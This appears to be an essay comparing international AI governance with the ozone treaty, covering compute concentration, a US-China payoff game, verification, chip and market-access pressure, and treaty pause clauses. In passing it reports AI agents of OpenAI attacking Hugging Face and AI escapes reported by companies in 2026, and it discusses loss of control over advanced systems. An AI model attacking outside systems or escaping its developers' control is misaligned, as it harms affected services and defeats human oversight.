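Ozone delegates also had common computer models for comparing proposals. No such model estimates how much a cap on AI training would reduce the chance of disaster, so a minister who asks what a cap would achieve will get a range of opinions. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) reports that AI developers have no common benchmark either, although nine of the twelve leading companies have set thresholds for when a model needs extra caution.

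### Two countries and their chips

About a dozen companies made CFCs in the 1980s, by Solomon's count. The most capable AI systems also come from a small number of companies, and the computing power they need is even more concentrated. According to the Korea Times, the United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent, so two governments control about 90 per cent. In 1987, a similar share of CFC use was spread across all the industrial countries.

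Computing power is AI's closest equivalent to tonnes of CFCs. In the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), science advisers say inspectors could use it because large data centres are hard to hide, suppliers can withhold chips but not ideas, and officials can count operations per second. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) builds on this by proposing a computing threshold above which developers would have to accept audits of their models, security and management.

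The comparison with CFCs fails in two ways. A tonne of CFC-11 released in 1995 did as much damage as one released in 1985, but developers keep finding ways to get more from the same chips, so a fixed limit on computing power would become looser every year. A CFC factory also had to keep running to supply its customers, whereas a company that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) has supplied everyone permanently. Chinese models of this kind already run applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America, and although a treaty could restrict future models, it could hardly recall those already released.

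Having few producers helps negotiators only if those producers are willing to agree. The United States and Europe competed for CFC markets, but they were military allies. The United States and China, the two countries that matter most for AI, each see the other as the main danger.

### No replacement for the most powerful systems

Refrigerators still keep food cold with substitutes for CFCs. The strongest AI systems have no obvious substitute, because buyers and armies want the same capability that worries researchers. A country that gave it up would lose any benefits to its economy, research and defence. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, quotes Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Even Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who wants a slower pace, says that the United States and other democracies must keep their lead over China.

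Halons are a closer parallel to AI than spray cans are, because they had military uses and no good substitute. In 1987 the parties only froze halon consumption. If AI follows the same pattern, governments would accept a pause at existing levels more easily than a reduction, and they would ask for military exemptions.

Two proposals try to supply a substitute anyway. In the first, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest that if AI research becomes dangerously automated, companies should move people and computers from the riskiest work to safety or to spreading existing AI. Companies would still have products to sell, but a rival that ignored the rule would have better ones.

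The other proposal is to ban only the extreme case. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, an essay from June 2026, proposes prohibiting AI vastly more capable than people. It answers the military objection by arguing that nobody has a way to control such a system, so its builder could not use it as a weapon and a state would give up nothing useful by agreeing to the ban. The reply is that each step towards superintelligence may be useful and controllable, and nobody knows which step is the last safe one. A general who accepts the essay's argument about superintelligence can therefore still want the next model.

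### When holding back pays

The EPA estimated that controlling CFCs would bring the United States benefits worth about 65 times the costs, even if it acted alone. A similar estimate for AI would require choosing a probability of catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, puts the chance that advanced AI ends humanity within thirty years at 10 to 20 per cent, while others think it is close to zero. Fist and colleagues support preparation but are not certain that the benefits of slowing down outweigh the drawbacks.

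The probability also determines whether two rivals can cooperate. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a paper for the American research organisation RAND, starts with a single-round prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Both would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each has an incentive to sabotage the other. When Root adds risks that would hurt both countries, such as losing control of the systems, cooperation becomes possible.

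A simpler game with invented numbers shows why. Each country either holds back or races. If both hold back, each gets 3. If one races alone, it gets 5 and the other gets 0, and if both race, each gets 1. Now suppose that each country that races adds a chance *q* of a catastrophe that costs both countries 10:

racing alone: 5 − 10*q*

holding back while the other races: 0 − 10*q*

both racing: 1 − 20*q*

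| Chance *q* | If the other holds back | If the other races | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Hold 3, race 5 | Hold 0, race 1 | Race |
| 15% | Hold 3, race 3.5 | Hold −1.5, race −2 | Race only if the other holds back |
| 25% | Hold 3, race 2.5 | Hold −2.5, race −4 | Hold back |

A country prefers joint restraint to racing alone once *q* is above 20 per cent. If the loss from the catastrophe were 100 instead of 10, a chance above 2 per cent would be enough. The legal scholars Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on the most advanced AI is already the rational choice for both the United States and China. In the example, that is true only for governments that take the shared danger seriously.

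A visible signal could therefore help by raising the figure that officials have in mind, but it would have to convince both governments. In the bottom row of the table, a government that believed in the danger would hold back even while a sceptical rival raced, and would get the second-worst result in the table. This was less of a problem in the ozone talks, because the United States expected to gain from cutting CFCs whatever others did.

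### Proof that the other side has stopped

Even if two governments both want restraint, each needs to know whether the other is cheating. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* models two rivals that first choose how closely to oversee their own AI companies and then, in each round, whether to comply, race openly or cheat in secret. In the model, fear of catastrophe deters some cheating, but a state that simply wants to be first stops cheating only if it expects to be caught.

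They also find that a state that cannot monitor its own AI industry cannot prove to a rival that it is complying. The United States is poorly placed to do this. OpenAI took a week after its agents' attack on Hugging Face ended to trace the attack to them, so the government could hardly have vouched for the company. The researchers recommend domestic licences, inspections, incident reports and registers of computing power to prepare for an international agreement. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, are more confident that governments can constrain the development and release of frontier AI in ways that others can verify and independently audit.

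Inspections can expose secrets, a problem that ozone inspectors never faced. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* describes the talks on banning nuclear tests in early 1963. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed inspections. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept, because inspectors could also spy. The treaty that followed did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspecting. Monitoring AI training raises the same problem, since a record detailed enough to prove that a training run was harmless may also reveal how to copy it.

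Air measurements helped to police the ozone treaty by revealing CFC-11 emissions from eastern China. A secret AI training run leaves no such trace where everyone can measure it. Inspectors could look for power stations and chip deliveries instead, but these are harder to find once a country has a reason to scatter or disguise them.

In the RAND model, the threat of retaliation deters cheating less as the end of the game approaches. In the risk-free version described above, a country that cheats gains 2 in the first round, because it gets 5 instead of 3, then loses 2 in every later round in which its rival races in return. If the rival retaliates, cheating leaves the country worse off when ten rounds remain, but in the last round the rival has no chance to respond. As governments come to believe that AGI is close, they approach that last round. Strong evidence that AI is becoming dangerous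 might therefore arrive together with evidence that AGI is close, when an agreement is hardest to enforce.

### A penalty for staying out

The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions gave countries a reason to join, and AI policy already has a similar tool in American export controls on advanced chips. Belfield proposes turning these controls into a Secure Chips Agreement, a non-proliferation treaty for chips. But a country could escape Montreal's restrictions by joining and cutting its CFCs. If the United States intends to keep its lead whatever China does, chip controls give China no reason to accept limits and a good reason to make its own chips.

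Customers could also apply pressure. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr that countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU members make access to their combined markets conditional on testing before release and independent audits. This resembles the Montreal approach more closely, because any company could gain access by meeting the standard. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, wants an American version, in which a standards body funded by the laboratories would test models for up to 30 days before release. Testing would be voluntary at first, but later a model would have to pass before companies could deploy it in the United States. The rule would cover foreign models too, but TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* notes that Hassabis does not explain how the body would compel Chinese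 developers to submit theirs.

Restricting market access works on companies that want to sell, but it does little about a model that a government keeps for itself or that people can download free. A country that shut out the best AI would also hurt its own firms, whereas countries in the ozone treaty were glad to keep out cheap refrigerators made with CFCs. Pressure from customers could probably bring about testing and reporting, but it is much less likely to stop a state from building a system it thinks will decide a war.

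### Before the next warning shot

Some writers conclude that governments should not wait for a better signal. The Persuasion essay, published a month before the Hugging Face attack, already described the chance to act as narrow and closing. It argues for negotiating the ban at once because, in its view, research on controlling AI is falling behind what AI can do. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, accompanies a book that argues superintelligence would kill everyone. The draft adds that the danger may not become clearer before it is too late.

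A *Foreign Affairs* essay, which Minval Politika's *Проблема аналогии между ядерным оружием и ИИ* summarises in Russian, says that AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima, which turned fear into political action. The escapes that AI companies reported in 2026 alarmed Washington, but they were remote from most people's lives and caused no widespread damage. The essay says they are therefore unlikely to sustain the pressure needed for lasting oversight, and that the world cannot wait for an event that would.

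The ozone hole was a warning that did unusually little harm, because it formed far from most people and was reversible, though slowly. An AI incident would have to be bad enough to move governments and mild enough to leave them able to respond, and nobody can ensure that the next one will be both. That is a good reason not to rely on a warning, but governments may not act without one. They did not agree on limits at Vienna in 1985, when the theory of ozone depletion was well developed but no loss had been measured.

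Acting early also risks limiting the wrong thing. Estimates of ozone loss rose and fell by large amounts between 1976 and 1984, and forecasts about AI rest on less evidence. Fist and colleagues worry about bad regulation, but also about delay. They expect a backlash against AI to produce poorly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on new data centres, if officials have nothing better prepared. They recommend steps that would be worth taking even if the danger turned out to be small, such as improving the technology for verifying agreements. They say their preferred way of slowing AI will be impossible later without preparation now.

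*International Agreements on AI Safety* goes further, proposing a treaty that governments would sign in advance. Companies could continue development under audit, and a network of national safety institutes would have the authority to pause it if the risks became unacceptable. Governments that cannot agree that AI is too dangerous today might still agree on what they would do if it were. Similarly, the Montreal Protocol committed its parties to review the limits as the science changed, and they used those reviews to turn a cut into a phase-out.

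A pause clause is stronger than a review, so it is harder to get governments to sign. Negotiators would have to define "unacceptable" in a way that two rival governments could both check, such as a rate of unauthorised actions on an agreed test. A loose definition would let either side deny that a pause was due, while a precise one would invite the kind of bargaining that stalled over whether to allow three inspections or seven. If negotiators left the number out, governments would have to agree on it during the emergency that the clause was meant for.
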